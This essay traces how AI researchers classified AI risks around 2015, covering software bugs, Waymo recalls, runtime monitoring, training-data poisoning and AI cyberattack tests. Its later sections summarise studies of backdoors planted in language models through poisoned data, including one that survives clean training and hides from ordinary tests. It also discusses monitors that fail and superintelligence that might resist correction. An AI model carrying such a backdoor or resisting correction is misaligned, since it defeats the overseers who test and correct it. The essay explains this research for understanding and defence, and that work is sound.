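# How leading AI researchers classified the risks of AI around 2015

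## The 2015 statements and the debate they answered

In 2015 Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, two senior researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), published two short texts on the dangers of AI. Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scholarly society of AI researchers, and Horvitz was a former president. *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a statement published online in January, listed three risks. *Rise of Concerns about AI*, an article published in October in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals, listed five: bugs, cyberattacks, machines following instructions too literally, control passing between people and machines, and effects on the economy.

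AI had made the newspapers because of the danger that a machine far more intelligent than people could become impossible to stop. Dietterich and Horvitz judged this improbable and treated it as a variation on the risk of badly given instructions rather than as a separate class.

Both men built the kind of system they wrote about. Dietterich, a professor at Oregon State University, was using AI to work out where crews should clear vegetation from forests to reduce wildfire damage. Horvitz ran Microsoft Research's main laboratory in Redmond, Washington. In a video that accompanied *Rise of Concerns about AI*, the October article in Communications of the ACM, Dietterich said the new attention felt odd because people had told AI researchers for years that computers were too stupid for the work ever to succeed, and were now telling them that computers were getting too smart.

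### The warnings of 2014

At an MIT symposium in October 2014, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, called AI the biggest existential threat to mankind. He compared its makers to a man in a story who summons a demon and is sure he can control it. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, reported that Musk also wanted an international regulatory framework for AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave his own warning in December. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported his reasoning that a full artificial intelligence would redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up.

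Much of this echoed *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He compared the position humanity might one day be in to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Humans have one advantage, which is that they make the first move, and Bostrom asked whether they could set the starting conditions so that they would survive what came next.

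The central term in the debate, and in the book's title, is "superintelligence". Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had defined it as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in practically every field, including science, social skills and general wisdom. A machine that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Neither does a company or the scientific community, because it is not an intellect, even though it can do things no single person can. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence would run on and whether it would be conscious.

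The mechanism Hawking described is known as an intelligence explosion, a term that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. A machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better successor, which could then design a better one still. If each round is quick and the gains continue, the machines' ability would soon far exceed people's. People who expect superintelligence usually expect an intelligence explosion too, though not all of their predictions depend on one. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, thought human-level machines very likely if science keeps advancing, and expected superintelligence shortly after them.

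In this argument, the danger depends on the machine's objective as well as its intelligence. An objective is whatever people build, train or tell a system to achieve, often a quantity to maximize or minimize, such as the minutes a car takes to reach the airport. The fear is that a superintelligence will pursue an objective that differs from what people want, leading to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system.

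AI researchers mostly did not share Bostrom's fears about AI. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) reported that Musk and Bill Gates had recommended Bostrom's book and that it had become a best-seller. He also noted that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in the field. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Many of Etzioni's colleagues thought Bostrom's views were implausible, or a distraction from questions the technology was already raising.

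### What AI could do at the time

The researchers' confidence had a lot to do with what they saw in their laboratories. In the October article, Dietterich and Horvitz listed everyday uses of AI: route planning, speech recognition on telephones, face detection in photographs, web search, translation, and book and film recommendations. Hospitals used it to find the patients at highest risk of complications, and several companies were working on self-driving cars. Dietterich and Horvitz called these "wedges" of intelligence, separate abilities that researchers improved one at a time. They saw surprisingly little progress towards the general intelligence that most people imagine when they hear the word AI. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) were much more worried about the long term, but their paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, similarly described the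 field's successes as successes in "component tasks".

The gap was easy to see in robots. *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015) previewed a contest for rescue robots that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was about to hold. Each robot would have an hour to complete eight tasks that a person would probably finish in under ten minutes. None of the robots was autonomous, and they needed human help to climb into the driver's seat of a vehicle. Gill Pratt, who managed the contest, said that machine perception had made extraordinary progress in five years, but that "cognition", which robots need for planning and real autonomy, had made little.

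Slow robots are weak evidence about the future, though, because robots can improve quickly, and Markoff's own article includes an example. In DARPA's first contest for driverless vehicles, in 2004, no entrant got further than seven miles along a 150-mile course. A Stanford team won the prize the next year, and Google's self-driving car project grew out of the contest.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

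The 2015 texts drew on discussions that Horvitz started in 2008, when he was AAAI's president and commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel's page at AAAI lists 25 members, among them Etzioni, Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun and Dietterich, who later wrote the October article with Horvitz. The panel was to consider what AI might succeed at and when, respond to concerns about the loss of human control, and think about socioeconomic, legal and ethical effects.

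Horvitz had a defensive motive as well as a scholarly one. He told The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that AI researchers would eventually have to make some statement, because technologists and people worried about intelligent machines were becoming more vocal. Enthusiasts were awaiting the "singularity", the moment when machines overtake people and change becomes too fast to follow, and they reminded him of Christians awaiting the Rapture.

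The members worked in three subgroups. David McAllester led the one on pace, concerns and control, Milind Tambe the one on nearer-term challenges, and David Waltz the one on ethics and law. After months of email and telephone calls, 19 of them met in February 2009, as a photograph on the page for AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* shows. The chairs chose Asilomar, on the Californian coast, partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, but they did not consider the two cases fully alike. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that the biologists had faced an urgent situation, while progress in AI had been gradual and, to many AI scientists, somewhat disappointing.

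The panelists reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. McAllester's subgroup proposed telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and explaining why scientists were comfortable. The report contains no argument for the low likelihood, no estimate of it and no survey of the members. Some panelists asked for further work to define "intelligence explosion" and to separate its possible varieties. The request was sensible, but it was awkward to judge the likelihood of something that still needed defining.

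The New York Times expected a full report later in 2009, but AAAI's page for the panel has only the chairs' interim report and slides from a briefing that summer. So when Dietterich and Horvitz referred to the 2008–09 panel in 2015, they could cite a collective judgment by eminent people but not a published case that outsiders could check.

The judgment was not unanimous either. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, reports the personal opinion of McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control. He would not commit to a date, but he thought that machines could outthink people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. He expected two milestones, first computers that people can easily converse with and then an "AI chain reaction" in which a computer improves itself and repeats the process, which amounts to an intelligence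 explosion. Mitchell, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, arrived at Asilomar very optimistic about AI and left wanting to be more outspoken about the issues, especially how much personal data companies and others were collecting.

Most of the 2015 list already appears in the interim report. The members wanted better methods for verifying what complex systems will do, which became the class of bugs on the 2015 list. They also wanted smooth transitions between automated reasoning and human control, which became shared autonomy. They discussed malicious software that learns and reasons about its victims, although the 2015 emphasis was on attacks on AI systems themselves. Their terms of reference included economic effects. The report also shows the thinking behind the later ranking. Horvitz and Selman complained that the public and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the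 practical difficulties of putting AI to use, and they reported a wish to turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

### Horvitz's memo for a hundred-year study

Horvitz doubted that a single panel could settle such questions. In early 2014 he proposed that Stanford University host a century-long study of AI's effects on people and society, with a new panel of experts reporting every five years. Stanford agreed that June. His framing memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), outlined 18 topics for the study.

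The memo is the best evidence of how much the October article left out by reducing the subject to five classes. The memo has separate headings for privacy, warfare, criminal uses of AI, law, and the use of AI to persuade voters by stealth, none of which is a class in the article. Other headings are not about risk, such as those on neuroscience, the philosophy of mind, and the deaths and costs that result when hospitals are slow to adopt tools that already work. Horvitz expected such delays and missed opportunities to keep outweighing the concerns some people had voiced about AI.

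Other material reappeared in the 2015 texts with little change. In discussing collaboration with machines, Horvitz cited China Airlines flight 006 as a case in which passing control between automation and people went wrong, and a footnote in the October article cites the same flight. In discussing safety and autonomy, he asked whether a system could recognise when it lacked the knowledge to act, and then turn to people for help. Dietterich and Horvitz later called for the same ability as part of their remedy for machines that take instructions too literally.

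Loss of control is one of the 18 headings. Under it, Horvitz mostly asked questions about whether such outcomes are possible, how they could come about, and what people could do in advance to make them less likely. He allowed that they could develop slowly and insidiously as well as quickly. He also wrote that anxieties need an answer "even if they are unwarranted", and that research might calm them by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible. Under another heading, he asked whether premature fear of losing control could slow or shut down valuable research.

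### The January statement and its readers

The Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research, posted the opening of the January statement on its blog on 26 January 2015, during AAAI's winter meeting in Austin, Texas. In that opening, Dietterich and Horvitz described the AI that people already relied on, turned to recent talk of "superintelligent" systems that threaten human survival, and said that new technologies naturally bring new anxieties.

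The controversial passages came later in the text. A participant on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members had long worried about superintelligence, copied them into a post now titled *(misleading title removed)*. In them, Dietterich and Horvitz imagined telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would drive at 300 mph and run over pedestrians. They attributed both this example and fears of out-of-control superintelligence to people failing to instruct the machine correctly, which they called "not a new problem". They then wrote that AI doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact".

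The poster took this as a dismissal and objected on two grounds. First, the proposed cures assume a machine that can tell what most people would find reasonable and can notice when it has misunderstood its own actions. The poster thought both abilities were hopelessly beyond the AI of the day, so the problem was still unsolved, even if it was old. Second, Dietterich and Horvitz had not, in the poster's view, addressed the idea that superintelligence makes control qualitatively harder. The poster suspected them of assuming that the future holds a series of slightly better Siris and never a machine that does AI research better than they do.

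Another participant, who knew something of the two men's earlier views, objected that the excerpt broke off in the middle of a paragraph. The two men had gone straight on to say that much work remained, that programming errors, cyberattacks and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" all needed greater efforts, and that nobody should put AI in control of dangerous systems without a high degree of assurance that it would behave safely. A third commenter pointed out that both men were among the first signatories of an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial, and thought that they were trying to reassure the public while asking for money to do that research. The poster added the missing paragraphs and withdrew the title, but stood by the main point that the sentence about science fiction was there.

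Both sides had read Dietterich and Horvitz accurately. The missing sentences show that the two were not complacent about AI safety, so a summary that omits those sentences is misleading. But the work they asked for there concerned the three named risks, so including the sentences does not change their stated view of superintelligence.

Press coverage around the same time strengthened the impression that AI researchers were dismissing the long-term risks. The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* drew on a video that Horvitz recorded when he received an AAAI prize. In the video, he acknowledged the long-term worry that some AI systems might escape human control, but said that he "fundamentally" did not expect this. The BBC's reporter contrasted his view with those of Musk, Hawking and the British inventor Clive Sinclair. Sinclair thought it inevitable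 that machines would wipe out mankind.

Horvitz's reason was that he expected people to be "very proactive" about how they put AI systems into use. That forecast depends on human conduct and fails if developers are careless, so it doesn't justify relaxing precautions. The one worry he conceded was privacy, since AI can piece together ever more about a person from scattered data. Privacy is not among the risks named in either of the 2015 texts.

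### From three risks to five

By October, Dietterich and Horvitz had rewritten the disputed passages. The car in their example now drives at 125 mph, a speed a car can reach, and puts pedestrians and other drivers at risk instead of running people over. They cut the sentence about science fiction. In January they had treated fears of superintelligence in general as cases of faulty instruction, but in October they wrote that "many" of the dystopian scenarios are variations on that theme, which allows that some may not be. They also explicitly called for deeper study of whether superintelligence, or anything else, could lead to "even temporary losses of control".

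The revision also narrowed one rule. The January text contained an unconditional rule against putting AI in charge of potentially dangerous systems before its makers can give a high degree of assurance that it will behave. The nearest equivalent in the October text covers only cyberattacks, and requires people to be confident that AI can survive a large-scale attack before it takes over high-stakes decisions. It is unknown whether the criticism on the forum or in the press contributed to these changes.

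The list itself grew from three to five. Shared autonomy was not a new thought, since the January text already described pilots who take over from an autopilot without a clear picture of what the aircraft is doing. The authors had simply not counted it among their "three important risks". In October it received a number, and so did economic effects. The five classes, with the examples Dietterich and Horvitz gave, are:

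1. Bugs: errors in AI software, including bad behaviour when a system meets a situation its designers did not foresee.
2. Cybersecurity: attacks on AI systems, for instance by someone who tampers with the data they learn from.
3. The "Sorcerer's Apprentice": a system does what people told it to do and not what they wanted.
4. Shared autonomy: control passes quickly between a person and a machine, and the person is not ready for it.
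5. Socioeconomic impacts: automation changes who has work and who gets the wealth.

### What the authors ranked

The five risks are numbered, but Dietterich and Horvitz did not rank them by severity or estimate the probability or harm of any of them. They did treat economic effects differently from the rest. They wrote that current research was already addressing the other four risks, whereas the distribution of jobs and income is partly a matter for economic policy and lies beyond computer science.

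They ranked the work that researchers should do. Computer scientists, they wrote, must continue to investigate loss of control of machine intelligence "via any pathway", "even if we judge the risks ...". But "more importantly", they urged the research community to "focus intensively" on the five classes of near-term challenges. Linn (2015), in *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns, and here’s what researchers are doing*, a post on Microsoft Research's blog, included both points in her summary, which headlines of the time often did not.

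This ranking reflects likelihood and timing, but not severity. Multiplying probability by severity could still place a small chance of human extinction above a large chance of traffic accidents. Dietterich and Horvitz did not make that calculation or explain why they left it out. They argued briefly that an intelligence explosion was unlikely because computational complexity limits learning and reasoning, but conceded in the same sentence that nobody had explored the possibility in depth with formal methods. They also allowed that self-design might still bring significant jumps in competence.

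As they used the term, loss of control does not require a superintelligence. They wrote that an autonomous system could be especially dangerous without careful human oversight and failsafes if it had access to machines that synthesise biological molecules, to large weapons systems or to major portions of the world's financial markets. Such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent". Few of the people arguing about demons and Terminators in 2014 had made this point, which does not depend on any view about how capable AI will become.

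Some risks appear in more than one place in the scheme. The article lists economic disruption among the near-term challenges and again, near the end, among the "longer-term concerns". It treats superintelligence as a remote form of loss of control, ranked below the five classes, but also as a variation on the Sorcerer's Apprentice, which belongs to one of those classes and on which the authors want intensive work at once. These positions are compatible if the same research serves both, so that teaching a car to understand what its passenger really means also makes some progress on the problem of superintelligence.

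How much progress this was depends on the remedy, and the poster on LessWrong had identified the difficulty in January. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted machines that stop to "ask for directions" and stay open to feedback. A car that misjudges an instruction can be dangerous for a few minutes, until someone brakes. The superintelligence in Bostrom's book is frightening because it might not let anyone stop it, so a remedy that relies on the machine accepting correction has to work before the machine can resist.

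## Bugs: AI as software that may not work

In March 2015, shortly after Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for work on AI safety, Dietterich welcomed the money and the attention but said that "the biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work". He meant the algorithms that would drive cars, carry out rescues or operate weapons. *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015), a release from Dietterich's university, also gives his comparison with chess, where a computer that beats people can still make a wrong move. He wanted systems that stay safe "even when the AI components commit errors".

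The October article's class of bugs starts with ordinary programming errors, which someone eventually finds and corrects. Dietterich and Horvitz noted that engineers test and validate the software in autopilots and spacecraft with great care, and they wanted similar practices for AI.

Bugs are harder to fix in machine learning systems because nobody programs their behaviour directly. A training program adjusts a very large number of values until the system's outputs fit a set of examples. If the trained system then gets something wrong, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct.

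Software can also fail on surprising inputs, because designers cannot list everything a system will meet. On 20 April 2026 an empty driverless taxi owned by Waymo, the self-driving company of Google's parent, Alphabet, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road that it could not cross. Waymo reported the event to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On faster roads, the software could slow a car down and then drive it into standing water. Waymo did not yet have a repair, so it tightened the weather limits on where its cars could go and updated their maps, as NHTSA (2026) noted when it acknowledged the recall. These measures are close to what Dietterich had asked for, because they protect people even if the software cannot recognise a flood, but they still require someone to predict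 the bad weather.

### How much testing is enough

To deal with bugs, Dietterich and Horvitz first want developers to test the software before release and, where they can, prove that it behaves correctly. But passing every test is only weak evidence that the software has no rare failures.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that would have given such a clean run less than a 5% chance. The borderline value of p satisfies

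(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about three in a thousand.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death by the end of 2015. By the same rule, this showed only that its death rate was below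 roughly 230 per 100 million miles, a limit about 200 times the rate for human drivers.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, and one death during the test raises it to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that self-driving cars match human drivers. Road testing can therefore measure frequent failures fairly quickly, but before release it is nearly useless for measuring the rare failures that kill people. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other methods as well.

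Fleets have grown a great deal since then. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that pace it would reach 275 million miles in early 2027. But Waymo is accumulating those miles on public roads, after release, and the calculation assumes that the system being tested stays the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes an exchange on a system-safety mailing list in which Lorenzo Strigini made this point about the RAND argument. A company that keeps updating its software is, strictly speaking, testing a new system after each update. Earlier miles still provide some evidence if the change is small, but the formula does not measure how much.

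Another reason to test language models repeatedly is that, unlike a conventional program adding two numbers, they may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the next will be correct.

### A second process that watches the first

Since tests cannot cover everything, Dietterich and Horvitz proposed a second process that continually observes the system after release, checks that its behaviour fits the designer's "core intentions", and steps in or raises an alarm if it does not. Engineers call this runtime verification.

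In one work they cited, *ROSRV* (2014), Huang, Erdogan and colleagues built such a monitor for robots that use the Robot Operating System, a popular open-source framework. In these robots, separate programs handle the cameras, motors and other parts, and send each other messages. When one program looks up another's address, ROSRV returns the address of a monitor instead, so the messages pass through the monitor, which can forward, change or drop them. This works without changing the robot's own programs.

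Huang and colleagues tried this on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun. Nothing in its software stopped it from shooting itself, so they wrote a rule to prevent this. Whenever the robot reports the position of its joints, the monitor reads the tilt of the gun and records "safe" if the value is above −0.45 and "unsafe" otherwise. Whenever a command to fire arrives, the monitor drops it if the latest record is "unsafe". With the rule switched on, the LandShark could still shoot at the ground but no longer at itself. Monitoring delayed messages by only a few milliseconds.

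The monitor compares two numbers and has no representation of damage or danger. It works because a person had already figured out which angles were dangerous and written them down. The rule protects only the robot, so it would still let the LandShark shoot a bystander.

The weak point of this remedy is that somebody has to translate the designer's core intentions into conditions on quantities the machine measures, and has to think of each condition before the failure it is meant to prevent. This is easy for a gun's tilt, because a sensor measures the angle. A rule about children getting off a bus is much harder to monitor, because the car's only information about the bus may come from the same learned perception software whose mistakes the monitor is supposed to catch. A second, independent detector would help, but it would probably be a learned system too.

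### The school-bus recall

A fault in Waymo's cars in the autumn of 2025 shows how much such safeguards had improved. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus but then drove on too early.

Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had features to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. These features had not caused this behaviour until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it on to clear the way.

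Keeping clear of buses and stopping for them are both sensible rules. The problem arose because an update to one part of the software changed the effect of another, which tests of either part alone could easily miss. The timing also illustrates Strigini's point, because Waymo drove its first 100 million miles before the August release, so those miles could not have exposed a fault that the release introduced.

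The first case Waymo knew of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded away. A media report described an incident in Atlanta that day, possibly the same one, in which a car with no safety operator drove around the front of a stopped bus, near students who were getting off. That report prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while looking into a rise in such events, and the company corrected the software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

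The checks before release missed the problem. Monitoring caught it only afterwards, when staff reviewed incidents across the fleet. Dietterich and Horvitz had in mind a faster process that steps in as the car starts to move. The correction added part of the missing specification, so staying still for a school bus now takes priority over keeping out of its way.

Cars continued to pass school buses. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. It asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, found that five other vehicles had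 also passed the bus. By stopping to ask a person, the car had done roughly what Dietterich and Horvitz wanted a machine to do when in doubt.

Austin's school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating during the usual school pickup and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to ask the company whether it would comply. In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the software fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said that every affected car had the new software, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most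 Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The January case also shows that a later violation can have a different cause from the earlier ones.

Waymo has had similar trouble with closed freeways. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles because the software could take them into closed construction zones (NHTSA, 2026). It restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, according to its recall report (NHTSA, 2026). In November it issued another recall over closed freeway lanes, and one over cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. These came days after California banned robotaxis from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On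 The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the November recalls covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

The number of recalls is a poor measure of how dangerous the cars are, because it depends on how closely the company and the regulator look, and human drivers don't report themselves when they pass a school bus. But the sequence of recalls does show that fixing one known cause can leave cars failing in much the same way for other reasons.

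### Theorem proving and learned systems

Dietterich and Horvitz hoped that AI systems could be verified as well as tested. They wrote that the verification of ordinary software had made much progress, partly thanks to AI advances in theorem proving, and that AI systems needed similar practices. Theorem proving can cover every possible input at once, so it avoids the 3/n problem. AI systems have become far better at theorem proving since 2015 and now produce long proofs that a computer can check.

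A proof still needs an exact statement of what the program should do. Engineers can often write one for conventional code, including the conventional code around AI systems. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had formally verified a robot running under their monitor. Verifying one would require a mathematical model of the Robot Operating System, a proof that ROSRV calls each monitor at the right moment, and a proof that the generated code enforces the written rules. This is laborious work on ordinary software, and better theorem provers should make it easier. A completed verification could guarantee that the LandShark's monitor never forwards a command to fire while the reported tilt is in the forbidden range.

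It would not guarantee that the reported tilt is correct, and with learned perception, most of the problem is ensuring that such reports are correct. A neural network is a mathematical function, so developers can prove some things about it, for instance that tiny changes to a particular image will not change the network's answer. Such a proof does not show that the answer was right. To prove that a car will stop for every school bus, someone would first have to define a school bus in terms of camera pixels, and developers use machine learning largely because nobody can write that definition.

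Advances in theorem proving help mainly with ordinary software, including the software that surrounds and restrains an AI system, and much less with the learned part. In its account of the school-bus fault, Waymo said it relied on validation, monitoring in the field and a quick correction, and did not mention formal proof. This is only one fault at one company, but a proof would have required someone to state, before the August release, that waiting for a school bus matters more than keeping out of its way.

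## Cyberattacks: AI as target, defender and attacker

A bug that appears once in ten million miles matters little to most passengers, but an attacker who finds it may be able to trigger it every day. Test mileage is therefore poor evidence of security, because the 3/n rule applies only to independent trials, and an attacker chooses the trials.

Cyberattacks are the second class of risk in the October article. Dietterich and Horvitz considered AI as vulnerable as any other software to viruses and similar malware, and thought it also gave attackers new openings. An attacker could tamper with the data a system learns from or alter its "utility model", the numbers that determine how much one outcome counts against another. A driverless car's utility model might weigh a passenger's time against the risk to pedestrians. An attacker who lowered the weight on pedestrian risk would make the car dangerous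 without breaking any other part of it.

They also expected AI to help with defence. Machine learning could identify the "fingerprints" of malware, and the second process they proposed for catching bugs could also detect abnormal behaviour in a system under attack.

### The missing attacker

Dietterich and Horvitz had each raised the possibility earlier that attackers might use AI too, but they did not mention it in this passage. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman reported the AAAI panel's discussion of how people, organisations and hostile governments might use AI for "malevolent purposes", such as malware that learns about its victims. They knew of no such case but wanted work on security and cryptography to start before evidence of such crimes appeared.

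Dietterich was more specific in an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose notes were published as *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*. He considered "AI-enabled crime" an important short-term risk. Intelligent malware that mutates had not yet appeared, but he thought it feasible, and he worried that its makers would not care how far the damage spread. His examples were malware that imitates users of banking websites, bots that spread false stories to move share prices, and automated insider trading, which he thought might already be happening. He also noted that no group within AI research worked on law enforcement. In March 2015, in the Oregon State University release that welcomed Musk's donation, he described people who use AI to attack other computers as a real threat and a good place to start the work. The October article did not mention these attackers.

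This may be because Dietterich and Horvitz introduced all five classes as risks that become pressing when society relies on autonomous systems for high-stakes decisions, and a criminal's AI doesn't make decisions for society.

Still, the omission affects who has to deal with this class of risk. If AI is only a target, the organisation that installs it takes on the risk, and can avoid it by waiting or by leaving a person in charge. But if AI can also be the attacker, a hospital that uses no AI can still lose its records to one that breaks into its network. Some of the responsibility then moves to the model's developer, who has to think about what customers will do with a system that works as designed. Better engineering can help an AI system withstand attacks, but it also makes an AI used for attacks more dangerous.

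### Poisoned training data

Tampering with training data, or "poisoning", may take much less effort than researchers had thought. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. In earlier studies, researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of that text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

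In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many doctored documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase. The team, mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the values that are adjusted during training. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents into each model's training text to teach it a harmless backdoor, which made it produce gibberish. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size.

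The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. They made up 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion tokens on which the smallest model normally trained, and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. If the attack's success depended on this share, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest model, roughly 22 times as many.

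Producing gibberish is far from a dangerous act, and Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a well-behaved assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. In its own summary of the study, Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the defender can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has chosen the documents.

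*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that training sets are far too large for people to inspect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) partly answers one of the open questions. It found that in small models that carry out tasks on a computer, a harmful backdoor survived later training on clean data and did not show up in ordinary tests of ability. The backdoor was stronger in the larger of these models. In the main experiments, the planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, a much larger share than in the 2025 study.

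Attackers can also use the second opening, a system's preferences. Modern language models rarely have a utility model that someone could edit by hand, but developers train many of them on records of which answers people prefer. Rando and Tramèr, cited by Souly and colleagues, planted a backdoor by poisoning such records. Dietterich and Horvitz were therefore right about both openings.

### AI that breaks into networks

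On 1 December 2026, AISI published evidence on AI as an attacker. It had built Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing attacks) that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Earlier AISI ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

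AISI gave OpenAI's models only a connection to the network and the goal of taking control of its research computers. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs are a small sample, but the method used for the cars gives 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra fails on this network less than about 22% of the time.

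Progress had been fast. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the new range to remain unsolved for much longer.

The test conditions limit what these results show. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results do not reflect public use (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Zorz lists other caveats in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, the systems lacked the newest patches, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small,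 with no cloud services or real users. Most companies' networks are different, but not necessarily harder to break into, because real users and old equipment give an intruder more to exploit.

The lack of human defenders probably matters most. Automated software on the machines looked for malicious activity, roughly as Dietterich and Horvitz had hoped, but did not stop either Astra model. Nobody was responding to alarms, however, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to respond. Not all teams are alert. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) described mock attacks by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, on two organisations. CISA's staff got into both. The water facility quickly detected and blocked them, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts.

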